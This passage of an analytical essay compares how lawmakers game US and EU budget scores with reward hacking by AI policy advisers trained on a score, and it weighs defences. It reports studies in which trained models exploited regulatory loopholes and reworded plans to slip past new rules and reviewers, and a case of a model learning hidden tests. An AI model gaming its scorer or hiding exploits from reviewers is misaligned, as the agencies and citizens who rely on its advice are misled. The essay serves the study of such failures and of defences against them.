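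A general chatbot that helps a legislator may flatter the legislator's existing views, but its developer has probably not trained it to score well on ten-year deficit estimates. An adviser trained on a budget score would be closer to the programming models, because a computer would score thousands of its attempts against fixed rules. It is reasonable to expect some reward hacking from such an adviser, although its developer could reduce it by correcting the scoring program or adding other training.

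Researchers could test this by adapting the method of Højmark and colleagues. They could teach one copy of an AI adviser that the scorer counts costs over ten years while officials want the lowest cost over thirty, teach a second copy the reverse, and ask both to design the same benefit. If only the first copy pushed costs into year eleven, that would be evidence that the adviser was serving the scorer rather than the officials.

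## Which defences have worked in budgeting, and would they work for AI advice?

Congress has adopted several rules against gaming budget scores, and budget analysts have proposed more. Some of the rules have stopped particular provisions, but lawmakers have often got round them by finding a variant that the wording did not cover or by voting to waive the rule. An AI adviser could not vote for a waiver, so some of these defences might work better on it, but it could try variants much faster than committee staff can.

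### Banning a known trick

The *Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010* (U.S. Congress, 2010) requires CBO's PAYGO estimates to ignore timing shifts that delay spending from year ten to year eleven or bring revenue forward from year eleven to year ten. Paying hospitals a day late to push the spending into year eleven would therefore not count as savings on the PAYGO scorecards.

The ban does not cover spending cuts that Congress brings forward, and the 2015 budget deal gained about $5 billion from Medicare that way. *Budget Gimmicks Increase Federal Spending and Mask True Costs of Legislation* (Bogie, 2017) describes an earlier package that used about $2.1 billion of the same kind of saving to help postpone a cut in doctors' pay. The new due date for pension-insurance premiums may have escaped the ban because the budget treats those premiums as negative spending, while the law mentions only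 revenue. Yet Budget Counsel's *S-Paygo (Contents)* reproduces an explanation from the Congressional Record, dated two weeks before the law's enactment, that described the ban as covering such income too.

The ban also does not cover shifts that take longer to reverse. A 2015 highway law capped the Federal Reserve's surplus fund at $10 billion and sent the excess to the Treasury, which was scored as a gain of more than $53 billion. Bogie quotes former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke as saying that smaller payments to the Treasury in later years would exactly offset the extra money.

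In 2015 the Senate tried to close some of these gaps with a budget resolution that would have stopped scorers from counting shifts that artificially brought savings into the ten-year window or pushed costs out of it. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Budget Process in the FY 2016 Congressional Budget Resolution*, the final agreement with the House left this rule out. Later that year Congress passed the two shifts in the budget deal.

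A ban can work when lawmakers have already identified the provision they want to stop. The 2010 law named the CLASS Act, the long-term care plan, and barred its savings from the ten-year scorecard less than six weeks before Congress enacted the plan. The Congressional Research Service reports that this kept $78.6 billion off the scorecard, though sponsors could still cite those savings as part of the health law's official score.

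It is hard to know how many timing shifts the 2010 ban prevented, because nobody records the provisions that drafters gave up on. But most of the shifts Congress used afterwards fell outside the ban's wording, which suggests that sponsors changed their methods.

AI systems have done the same in a simulation. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated settings with rules and a score. They based 32 of them on real regulations with loopholes that institutions had since closed, and removed those fixes. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, to write plans that scored well. Another model worked out what each plan would do and scored the result. Whenever a plan succeeded by exploiting a loophole, the system added a written rule against that exploit, and later plans that broke the rule earned nothing.

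Nobody told the trained model to look for loopholes, but its plans exploited 61 per cent of the loopholes that the real fixes had closed. The same number of plans sampled from the untrained model exploited 54 per cent. In a simulation of US drug-patent law, the trained model first found a loophole that Congress closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, and then others that Congress has only proposed to close.

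Liu and colleagues extended five of the runs from 10 rounds to 100. Scores usually peaked early, but the model kept finding loopholes until the end. Many later plans kept the original exploit and changed the wording to comply with the new rules. The rules often described what a successful plan had looked like, without removing what made it succeed. A budget scorer who bans moving payments from year ten to year eleven makes the same mistake if payments in year twelve still don't count.

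Larger penalties did not help much either. When the researchers multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first successful loophole but eventually found about as many. This may be because a plan that stays within the letter of the rules incurs few penalties, however large they are.

The team ran these simulations on only a few open models and did not test human reviewers or formal checks of the rules. The results are good evidence that banning tricks one at a time is a weak defence against a system that keeps training on the score, but they don't show how often a policy adviser would find a trick that matters. An agency could also use the same method to improve its own scoring, by training a model against its draft rules, having experts examine the loopholes the model finds, and fixing the rules before using them to judge advice.

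### Counting the years after the window

A broader defence is to limit what a bill may cost after year ten, whatever method its sponsors use. The Senate Budget Committee's *Budget Points of Order* lists a rule against legislation that would add more than $5 billion to deficits in any of the four decades after the budget window. Any senator can object to a bill on this ground, and overriding the objection takes 60 votes.

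An archived Senate list, also called *Budget Points Of Order*, shows that a version of this limit dates from the budget resolution for fiscal 2009. The limit did not stop the permanent fix for doctors' pay in 2015. Quinn (2015) reported in *Senate Passes Bill Stabilizing Doctors’ Payments, Adding $141 Billion to Deficit* that the Senate passed the bill by 92 votes to 8, although it was expected to add more than $350 billion to deficits in its second decade, over 70 times the limit.

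The rule may still deter bills with narrower support, but it has other weaknesses. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB) notes that it applies only in the Senate, and that a simple majority can repeal it in a new budget resolution. When senators revised it in 2015, they exempted legislation to repeal the Affordable Care Act, according to LegiScan's *US SCR11*. The rule also allows small shifts. The new premium date cost $2.6 billion after the window, and ten bills that each cost $4 billion in the next decade would all comply.

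The Byrd rule has no $5 billion allowance, and the Senate can use it to remove a single provision. But it tests only whether a reconciliation bill adds to deficits after the budget window, which is partly why the tax cuts of 2001 and 2017 had end dates. In 2017 some supporters of tax cuts wanted to lengthen the window to 20 or 30 years, which would have let the cuts last that long.

CRFB suggests fixing the Byrd rule's starting point at year ten and reviving an older rule that barred reconciliation bills from adding to deficits within the budget window too. Together, these changes would remove much of the incentive to give tax cuts an expiry date, because sponsors would have to pay for temporary cuts as well.

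For an AI adviser, lengthening the scoring period from ten years to thirty can be as simple as changing a setting in a program. Delaying a cost from year ten to year eleven would then no longer remove it from the score, but delaying it past year thirty would. Discounting makes this less rewarding. At a 3 per cent discount rate, moving a $10 billion payment past the cut-off improves the score by about $7.4 billion if the payment was due in year ten and $4.1 billion if it was due in year thirty. A thirty-year score also depends on less reliable forecasts, so it gives the adviser more errors to exploit.

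### Four bills that score at zero

CRFB also proposes two tests that would catch different kinds of gaming. A final-year test would bar a bill from adding to the deficit in year ten. The other would have CBO score temporary policies as permanent unless told otherwise.

Suppose sponsors want a benefit that costs $10 billion a year once it is fully in place. They could make it score at zero in at least four ways:

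- Version A makes the benefit permanent and pays for it with a tax of $20 billion a year that ends after year five.
- Version B ends the benefit after year five and pays for it with a permanent tax of $5 billion a year.
- Version C starts the benefit at $1 billion, adds $1 billion a year until it reaches $10 billion, and pays for it with a permanent tax of $5.5 billion a year.
- Version D makes the benefit permanent, adds a permanent tax of $9.5 billion a year, and moves an existing $5 billion payment from year ten to year eleven.

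The amounts below are in billions of dollars, and positive numbers add to the deficit.

| Version | Ten-year score | Year ten alone | Ten-year score if the benefit continues | Year eleven if the benefit continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: temporary tax | 0 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| B: benefit expires | 0 | −5 | +50 | +5 |
| C: benefit phases in | 0 | +4.5 | 0 | +4.5 |
| D: payment moves | 0 | −4.5 | 0 | +5.5 |

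The final-year test catches A and C, and the permanence test catches B, but neither catches D. The final-year test gives sponsors another reason to move payments out of year ten, because doing so makes that year look better. The 2010 ban on timing shifts would catch D, so narrow bans can be useful alongside broader tests.

The permanence test can also backfire if the scorer applies it to both costs and revenue. If the scorer assumed that the tax in version A also continued, the bill would appear to save $100 billion. Scorers could avoid this by extending temporary costs but not the temporary revenue that pays for them.

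A bill can pass a final-year test if its sponsors adjust only year ten. CRFB suggests an alternative test that covers years six to ten together. It gives the same results for these four bills, and would also have caught a real House bill from 2014. That bill permanently replaced Medicare's payment formula for doctors, at a cost of $138 billion, and saved $159 billion through a five-year delay in the requirement to have health insurance. The savings covered the cost over ten years, but the bill had a large net cost in the second five.

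None of these tests would help with neglect. A benefit that raises children's earnings in 25 years would still be scored only as a cost, and the final-year test would make the benefit harder to pass without a lasting offset.

Some estimates already assume that temporary provisions will become permanent, though Congress doesn't have to follow them. In June 2025, Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The House-Passed Reconciliation Bill* estimated that the House tax bill would add $2.8 trillion to deficits over ten years as written, before interest, and $4.4 trillion if its temporary provisions became permanent. The second figure required some judgement. The bill raised the child tax credit to $2,500 until 2028, then returned it to $2,000, indexed to inflation. Penn Wharton assumed that the credit would instead stay at $2,500 and then rise with inflation. This seems reasonable, but another analyst could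 have assumed something else.

The estimate appeared before the Senate passed its version, so senators could have known how much cost the expiry dates hid. They passed it anyway, using a baseline that showed no cost for extending the 2017 tax cuts.

An AI developer could make a second estimate count for more by having a scoring program estimate the cost of each recommendation both as written and as if it continued, and basing the adviser's reward on the higher figure. Calling free bus travel a two-year pilot would no longer make it look cheap, but the program would also penalise real trials. CRFB would let sponsors label a policy as temporary in the bill's text, but an adviser could learn to add that label to every recommendation. The agency could require a real trial to have a comparison group and a date for deciding whether to continue, since both are harder to fake than a label.

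### Interest and present value

The PAYGO law excludes interest on the debt, so a bill can spend now, save the same amount in year ten and count as paid for. CRFB would include interest, or score bills by their present value, which discounts later costs and savings.

Present-value scoring also removes most of the gain from a timing shift, but only if the scorer counts the year to which the payment is moved. Suppose a bill moves a $5 billion payment from the end of year ten to the end of year eleven. At 3 per cent, a present-value score that stops after ten years shows a saving of $3.7 billion. A score that includes year eleven shows a saving of $0.1 billion, which is roughly what the government gains by holding the money for a year.

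The federal budget already treats student loans in a similar way, by recording their expected lifetime cost at the start. As a result, almost $200 billion of the House bill's roughly $350 billion in ten-year education savings fell in fiscal 2025, according to the Penn Wharton Budget Model. Recording the lifetime cost at the start leaves less to gain from moving a repayment date, but it makes the score depend on forecasts of repayments and on the interest rate. If lawmakers choose that rate, they can use it to game the score, as pension smoothing shows.

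An AI adviser's scoring program could use present value too, provided the developer fixes the interest rate first and does not let the adviser propose it.

### Checking the score afterwards

The CBO Scoring Accountability Act, a 2025 proposal by Representative Andy Barr, would require CBO to review major laws after they take effect. If the actual cost differed from the estimate by more than 10 per cent, CBO would have to explain why. Federal agencies would have to supply the data. National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *New Legislation Seeks Greater Accountability for CBO’s Estimates* supports the bill.

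The foundation's strongest example is the tax credits for electric vehicles in a 2022 law. The official estimate of their cost was about $14 billion over ten years. Later estimates are much higher, from about $200 billion to $400 billion, partly because of a loophole for leased cars. A review could help scorers recognise similar loopholes in future bills.

Such a review would do less to counter gaming, because a gamed score can be an accurate forecast. If employers paid their pension-insurance premiums on the new date in September 2025, as CBO expected, a reviewer who looked only at the original window would find no error. To detect the gaming, the review would have to include October as well.

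An agency could similarly judge an AI adviser by what happens several years after officials follow its advice. For example, the housing ministry that counted new homes after five years could also check for flooded homes after fifteen. This would reveal some of what the first score left out. The developer would probably have replaced the adviser long before then, so the results would come too late to improve it, but the agency could still use them to correct its scoring program.

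Testing advisers on past decisions would be faster. An agency could describe a problem as it stood in 2005, ask for advice, and compare that advice with what later happened. But if a model's training data includes the outcome, its advice might reflect hindsight, and nobody knows what would have happened under a policy that no government tried. These tests would work best on obscure decisions with clear results, which may not be the ones officials care about most.

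### Who chooses the scorer?

Competing estimates can expose a weak assumption. Penn Wharton's estimate, for example, showed what the bill would cost if its provisions were permanent, which the official score did not. But sponsors may choose whichever estimate they like best. Suppose a bill's true cost is $100 billion, and five honest scorers make independent errors with a standard deviation of $20 billion. The lowest of their estimates will average about $77 billion. If Congress had to use the middle estimate, the figure it used would average $100 billion.

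Congress has been fairly good at resisting the temptation to replace CBO's scores with someone else's. Formally, the chairs of the budget committees provide the scores, so a chair could use another estimate. CRFB says this would be extraordinarily unusual, but in 2009 some members wanted to use the White House budget office's figures for health care legislation, and in 2017 a senator suggested that the health department score an amendment if CBO couldn't do so quickly enough. CRFB proposes requiring the committees to use CBO's scores and allowing members to object to a bill that dictates CBO's assumptions.

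Even a trusted scorer can't enforce the rules if the people it constrains can waive them. The Congressional Research Service counts 82 laws from 2010 to 2025 that kept some or all of their effects off the PAYGO scorecards, and five that wiped existing balances. Its report *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation* notes that a senator might use the Byrd rule to strike such an exemption from a reconciliation bill. For the 2017 tax cuts, Congress put the exemption in a separate law, which kept almost $1.5 trillion off the ten-year scorecard.

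An agency buying AI advice should therefore choose the scorer before it sees any results, and should not let the developer supply it. It could name the scorer in the contract, so that an official who wanted a particular policy could not switch scorers later without leaving a record. A developer that grades its own adviser has a reason to overlook faults. Even if it acts in good faith, it may build a scorer that misses the same things the adviser does.

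Independence is a limited protection, however, since sponsors who know CBO's rules have gamed its scores anyway.

### Published rules and withheld measures

Keeping scoring rules secret might make them harder for sponsors to exploit. Computer security researchers have long debated whether to rely on this kind of secrecy. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the modern view to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured the system. They accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but consider it risky to rely on this, because any flaw remains for someone to find and secrecy keeps out people who might have helped fix it.

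Keeping the scoring rule secret would work especially badly in Congress. Lawmakers and voters need to understand an official score in order to challenge it, and sponsors can learn much of a secret rule by submitting several versions of a bill. An AI adviser in training gets far more chances, perhaps thousands of scores, and could learn that late payments score well without ever reading the rule, much as GPT-5.6 Sol learned about METR's hidden tests.

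A measure can stay hidden if nobody uses it to train the adviser. A benefits office could reward an adviser for lower running costs while separately tracking how much time applicants spend on forms. If costs fell but applicants spent longer on forms, the office would know that the adviser was neglecting something. But if the office tried 100 versions of the adviser and kept the one that did best on applicants' time, that result would make the adviser look better than it was. The office would then need another measure that it had not used to train or choose the adviser.

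Security researchers use coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the developer privately and publishes it after allowing time for a fix. Some companies also pay outsiders who report flaws. A scoring office could similarly publish its general rules while briefly withholding the details of any newly discovered way to game them.

The office could also publish a rule but leave part of it to chance. For example, it could announce that it will judge each recommendation over a period of 10 to 29 years, and draw the number only after the adviser has finished. Delaying a $10 billion payment from year ten to year eleven would then help only if the draw is ten, which has a one in twenty chance, so the expected gain falls from $10 billion to $500 million. Everyone can inspect the rule, but learning it doesn't tell the adviser when the period will end. Training could still favour the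 delay slightly, and longer delays would gain more, so the office would also need other checks.

### Reviewers and warnings

Agencies could use AI reviewers to check more proposals for gaming than people have time to read. Liu and colleagues tested a simple version by asking the model that had found the loopholes whether its own plans were exploitative. On average it flagged only 37 per cent of them. It did better when a plan raised an obvious legal or ethical problem, but often missed plans that relied on unclear procedures or on how several rules interacted.

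Ordinary safety training offered little protection either. Models often refused direct requests for loopholes, but almost never refused to write high-scoring plans, even when those plans used the same kinds of loophole.

A reviewer this weak would add little in the earlier example of choosing among 1,000 proposals. If it removed a random 37 per cent of the proposals containing tricks, the chance that the winner contains one would fall only from 88 per cent to about 77 per cent. A reviewer that caught nine in ten would lower it to 24 per cent.

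A separate reviewer with a list of known tricks might do better. In the same study, another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether a plan exploited a loophole that a particular fix had closed, and it agreed with human judges in 93 of 100 cases. This is easier than recognising a new loophole, and the two results come from different models, so they are not directly comparable. But they suggest giving reviewers a list of budget gimmicks, such as the 20 types that CRFB describes, and asking about each one, though people would still need to look for new tricks.

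The agency should also be careful about training the adviser on the reviewer's verdicts. An adviser that lost reward whenever the reviewer objected could learn to avoid tricks, but it could also learn to describe them in ways the reviewer accepts. The agency could train the adviser with one reviewer and keep a second out of training, then check whether the second finds problems that the first no longer reports.

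An agency could also require every recommendation to come with a statement of what its score leaves out. For the package that contained a $10 billion benefit but received a score of zero, the statement would give the cost after year ten, with and without an extension, and name the offsets that disappear. For the shorter benefits form, it would estimate how much time applicants lose. The adviser has an incentive to make these effects sound minor, so someone with no stake in the score should write or check the statement.

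CBO's experience suggests that such warnings are better at informing people than at changing their decisions. In 2014 the House passed pension smoothing by a wide margin despite CBO's warning about underfunded plans. An agency could give the statement more force by publishing it alongside the score and having it signed by the official who approves the policy.

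## Is a gamed score still better than none, and how far does the comparison carry?

Lawmakers have found ways around so many budget rules that it is fair to ask whether the rules do any good. The question is hard to answer because the record includes the gimmicks but not the bills that lawmakers never wrote for fear of a bad score. Some of the best American evidence comes from Medicare's payments to doctors, where Congress faced the same cost year after year.

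### Paying for the "doc fix"

A 1997 law created the Medicare payment formula that Congress kept overriding. The formula cut doctors' fees in 2002, and Congress blocked every later cut with temporary patches known as doc fixes. Budget scorekeepers counted each patch as a cost.

The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB) says Congress paid for 98 per cent of these patches, measured by months. The Incidental Economist's *How Congress’s doc fixes have been (mostly) fiscally responsible* quotes its calculation that, from 2004, lawmakers offset the cost of 120 of 123 months. Excluding a couple of small gimmicks lowers the figure to 95 per cent. The share is similar in dollars. Heritage Action's *Fast Facts* quotes CRFB's estimate that the patches cost about $175 billion and the savings came to roughly $165 billion, or 94 per cent.

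CRFB's *The Path to $165 Billion of Savings* calls those savings deficit reduction, which is true only against one baseline. The patches and their offsets together saved $165 billion compared with blocking the cuts to doctors' fees without offsetting the cost, but they added about $10 billion to deficits compared with letting the cuts happen. The first comparison is the better test of what scoring achieved, since Congress clearly did not want the cuts, but it assumes that Congress would not have adopted the same savings anyway.

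The history of some offsets supports that assumption. The commission that advises Congress on Medicare had warned for years that the programme overpaid long-term care hospitals and rehabilitation centres. Congress acted on this when it needed to pay for cancelling a 10 per cent cut in doctors' fees due in 2008. In 2014 it paid for another such postponement partly by aligning Medicare's prices for laboratory tests with those private insurers paid. CRFB finds it hard to imagine Congress seriously considering such reforms without the need for offsets. It can't prove this, but at least some of the ideas had been available for years.

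The offsets were also weaker than the percentages suggest. CRFB (2015) concedes that they often came with a ten-year lag. Gleckman's *Budget Gimmicks Are Alive and Well in the Payroll Tax Cut* examines a ten-month patch from 2012 that cost about $18 billion, mostly in the first two years, while the savings began in 2014 or later. Within four days, the Senate's Democratic leader had promised to restore one of the cuts. Late savings can still be real, though. CBPP's *Congress Has Allowed Most Previous Medicare Cuts to Take Effect* found that lawmakers let the vast majority of Medicare savings in the big deficit-reduction laws since 1990 take effect.

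In 2015 Congress repealed the formula permanently and stopped offsetting the full cost. The repeal cost about $200 billion over ten years. Reason's *Doc Fix Deal* reports that Congress offset a little less than a third of that, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that the repeal would add $141 billion to deficits. If Congress had offset the repeal at the same rate as the patches, it would have found about $188 billion in savings instead of about $59 billion.

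The figure of more than $500 billion over two decades comes from CRFB, not CBO, and is less certain because it depends on a second decade of forecasts. CRFB found that the repeal would still increase the debt over 20 years, although supporters argued that charging better-off patients more would eventually outweigh the cost.

Both estimates also assume that doctors' fees would otherwise have fallen by 21 per cent. If Congress would have kept blocking the cuts without offsetting the cost, the repeal's offsets were a net saving, provided the repeal did not raise fees further. Much of the $141 billion therefore comes from Congress no longer finding offsets, rather than from paying doctors more than before. Congress seems to have found about $17 billion a year in offsets because of the score, but the score was not enough to make it find $200 billion at once.

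Scores also keep some spending out of bills. In Statecraft's *How to Forecast the American Budget*, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who ran CBO from 2003 to 2005, recalls that the angriest members were those whose pet projects were left out because of their scores. These projects were often small, such as a dam that someone had promised to voters. His account doesn't show whether they deserved to be left out.

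### How much of Europe's adjustment was real?

Von Hagen and Wolff studied the European Union's limits on deficits and debt using data on 15 countries from 1980 to 2003. Before 1998, the stock-flow adjustment, which is the gap between the growth in debt and the reported deficit, had almost no correlation with the deficit (−0.03). After the rules took full effect, the correlation was −0.53, so countries with larger gaps tended to report smaller deficits.

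In the main regression, each increase in the gap of 1 per cent of national output was associated with a reported deficit 0.25 percentage points lower. Among governments running deficits, the relationship appeared mainly where debt was growing by more than 3 per cent of output a year, where the deficit limit would have forced a change. In those cases, each such increase was associated with a deficit about 0.6 points lower.

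But borrowing also slowed. Leaving the adjustments aside, debt had been growing by about 4.5 per cent of output a year, and von Hagen and Wolff found that this fell by almost three percentage points after 1998. They compared only earlier and later years, so their result can't separate the effect of the rules from everything else that changed.

Alt and colleagues found that unexplained debt grew as elections approached in countries with opaque budgets. They estimated that, at Portugal's level of transparency, recording subsidies as share purchases and recording bills late added about 0.6 per cent of output for each year closer to an election. That is a fifth of the 3 per cent deficit limit, enough to matter but much less than the whole deficit.

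Some later research exaggerates the hidden debt. Alves, Mendes and Leal (2026), in *Stock-Flow Adjustments and Fiscal Sustainability in the European Union*, show how a sign error in the formula can cause this. If a government runs a deficit of €5 billion and its debt rises by €5 billion, the unexplained gap is zero, but a researcher who enters the deficit with the wrong sign gets €10 billion. For countries on the euro area's periphery between 2008 and 2015, the wrong formula gives an average gap of 14.5 per cent of output, while the corrected one gives −0.5 per cent. The corrected gap did not predict weaker budgets in later years.

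This does not overturn the 2006 result. Von Hagen and Wolff used the right sign, and the error would have made large gaps appear alongside large deficits, the opposite of what they found. The corrected series also has a problem, because it subtracts one year's ratio of debt to output from the next year's, and growth in output lowers that ratio even if a government hides nothing. If debt is 60 per cent of output and the economy grows by 4 per cent a year, including inflation, this effect alone would produce a gap of about −2.3 per cent. Alves and colleagues report an average of −2.4 per cent, so their figure is poor evidence that little debt was hidden.

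The clearest evidence that budget limits actually restrain governments comes from small Italian towns. *The economic consequences of fiscal rules* (Potrafke 2023) describes a study of limits that Italy's government imposed on municipalities in 1999 and relaxed in 2001 for those with fewer than 5,000 people. Researchers compared towns just above and just below that size. Once the limits were relaxed, the smaller towns ran deficits about 30 per cent larger over four years and charged lower taxes. The towns hadn't chosen the limits, so the result can't simply reflect thrifty places adopting strict rules. The lower taxes are also hard to explain as an accounting trick.

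De Jong and Gilbert (2018), in *Fiscal discipline in EMU?*, studied how national governments responded when the EU told them to reduce an excessive deficit. For each additional 1 per cent of output in deficit reduction that the EU recommended, governments planned cuts or tax rises worth almost 1 per cent of output and delivered about 0.8 per cent. They caution in a VoxEU article that most governments would eventually have corrected large deficits anyway.

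The same article finds more truth in the complaint that the procedure made governments tighten budgets during downturns than in the complaint that nobody enforced it. The rule reduced the deficits it measured, but it may also have reduced jobs and output, which it did not measure.

### Billions and trillions

Some tricks distort a score far more than others:

| Device | Amount it kept out of a score or counted as savings |
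|---|---|
| Pension-insurance premiums due a month earlier (2015) | $2.6 billion |
| Pension smoothing in a highway law (2014) | $6.4 billion |
| Protecting doctors' fees for ten months instead of ten years (2012) | More than $180 billion |
| Current-policy baseline for the Senate's tax bill (2025) | Nearly $3.8 trillion |

Later scores did include the costs in the third row as Congress passed each new patch, but short extensions of many policies can still add up to a large sum. Bloomberg BNA calculated that doc fixes and other temporary patches had cost $968 billion since 2000.

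Holtz-Eakin says that a score's main purpose is to rank proposals correctly, and that getting the exact cost right is secondary. By that standard, many payment shifts do little harm. Suppose plan A costs $300 billion over ten years and plan B costs $200 billion. Moving a $5 billion payment for A out of the ten-year window still leaves B looking cheaper, as it should. But writing A to expire after five years cuts its score to $150 billion and makes it look cheaper than B, even if everyone expects Congress to renew it.

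A reviewer with limited time should therefore check the end dates, the length of the window and the baseline before looking for odd payment dates. With AI advice, an agency or developer chooses some of these as settings in the scoring program before the adviser writes anything, so an official who examined only the adviser's plans would miss those settings.

Small tricks could matter more for AI advice than they have in Congress. The Senate's change of baseline was as large as about 750 payment shifts of $5 billion each, more than Congress could ever pass. But if hundreds of towns used the same AI adviser, it could put the same small trick into each town's budget.

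### Better than what?

Whether a gamed score is better than none depends on how an official would choose without it. In the best-of-n example, which had 1,000 proposals, some containing a trick, the highest-scoring proposal was worth 0.63 on average, while one picked at random would have been worth about zero. But an official who read only ten proposals, was as accurate as the score and was not fooled by the trick would have found one worth about 1.1.

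In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar comparison for software that helps public bodies make decisions about individuals. They borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without the software, such as leaving bail to a judge's discretion or allocating housing by fixed priority groups, both of which also have biases.

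They also warn that a system can predict accurately without improving anyone's life. Its effect depends on what people do with the predictions. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for spotting pupils likely to drop out suggested little or no effect. These systems do not recommend policies, but an agency could test scored policy advice the same way, giving it to some offices and not others and comparing what happens to the people they serve.

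### Where AI advice differs

Budget scores are all in dollars, which makes them easier to challenge than scores of policy advice. If a bill moves a $5 billion payment outside the years the score covers, a critic can show exactly how far the score is wrong. Advice on whether to close a village school involves money, children's journeys and what the school means to the village, and someone has to decide how much each counts before the advice can be scored. The danger is greater here because an adviser can favour one set of values without making a provable error. But people may be more willing to question a score for "fairness" than one in dollars.

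Budget tricks can also be visible. Anyone can read a bill's expiry date, and the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget has catalogued 20 types of gimmick. In *Fiscal gimmickry in Europe*, Koen and van den Noord quote a retired statistician who said of one ruling, "we were discussing a trick and we all knew it". But some tricks still escape notice. Koen and van den Noord left out undisclosed ones and described what remained as the tip of the iceberg.

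An AI adviser might consider 500 options and show an official three. If it had discarded every option whose benefits came after ten years, the official would see nothing wrong with the remaining three. This makes neglect a larger danger than in budgeting, though an agency could reduce that danger by saving every option and its score. Outsiders could then learn more about how the adviser chose than they can about committee staff's private exchanges with CBO.

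Legislators' motives are easier to predict than an AI adviser's. An auditor who knows that European governments hid more debt before elections can look harder in those years. An AI adviser doesn't need to win an election or get a dam built, so the danger is probably smaller unless someone has trained or selected it on a score. In that case the danger may be larger, because the adviser's tendencies can change during training without any outward sign. Researchers needed a specially designed experiment to detect such a change in OpenAI's o3.

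Retraining should reduce the danger. Several bodies must agree before the guideline on tax-enforcement revenue can change, whereas an agency that found a similar fault in its own scoring program could correct it and retrain the adviser without waiting for anyone else. But an agency that kept changing its program could not compare this month's advice with last month's, and would have to test each new version of the adviser. Holtz-Eakin explains that CBO normally freezes its baseline, even when the economy changes, so that it can compare bills consistently.

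AI can also make tricks easier to expose, for example by calculating what every proposal would cost in the first year after the period its score covers. This reduces the danger most for towns and small agencies that have no equivalent of CBO or CRFB. Congress would gain less, since it repeatedly used pension smoothing after analysts had explained what was wrong with it.

### Is the comparison misleading?

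A sceptic could argue that the history of budget gimmicks is mainly about politics. Legislators already wanted policies that the rules blocked, and they had the power to waive or rewrite those rules. An AI adviser has no policy of its own to get past the rules, and officials can ignore its recommendations. The doc fixes and the Italian towns also suggest that imperfect scores and limits can do some good. An agency that refused to score advice for fear of gaming might instead rely on whichever adviser wrote most persuasively.

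This is a good reason not to expect AI advisers to behave like members of Congress, but a weaker reason to think gaming won't happen, because neither the best-of-n example nor the experiment with simulated regulations depended on a political motive. Officials can also supply that motive through their requests.

How often this would happen depends on how agencies use the advice. An agency that asks a general chatbot for ideas and then works out the costs itself faces little risk from this particular problem. The risk is much greater if an agency trains an adviser on ten-year deficits and adopts the best-scoring of 1,000 plans, even if everyone involved is honest.
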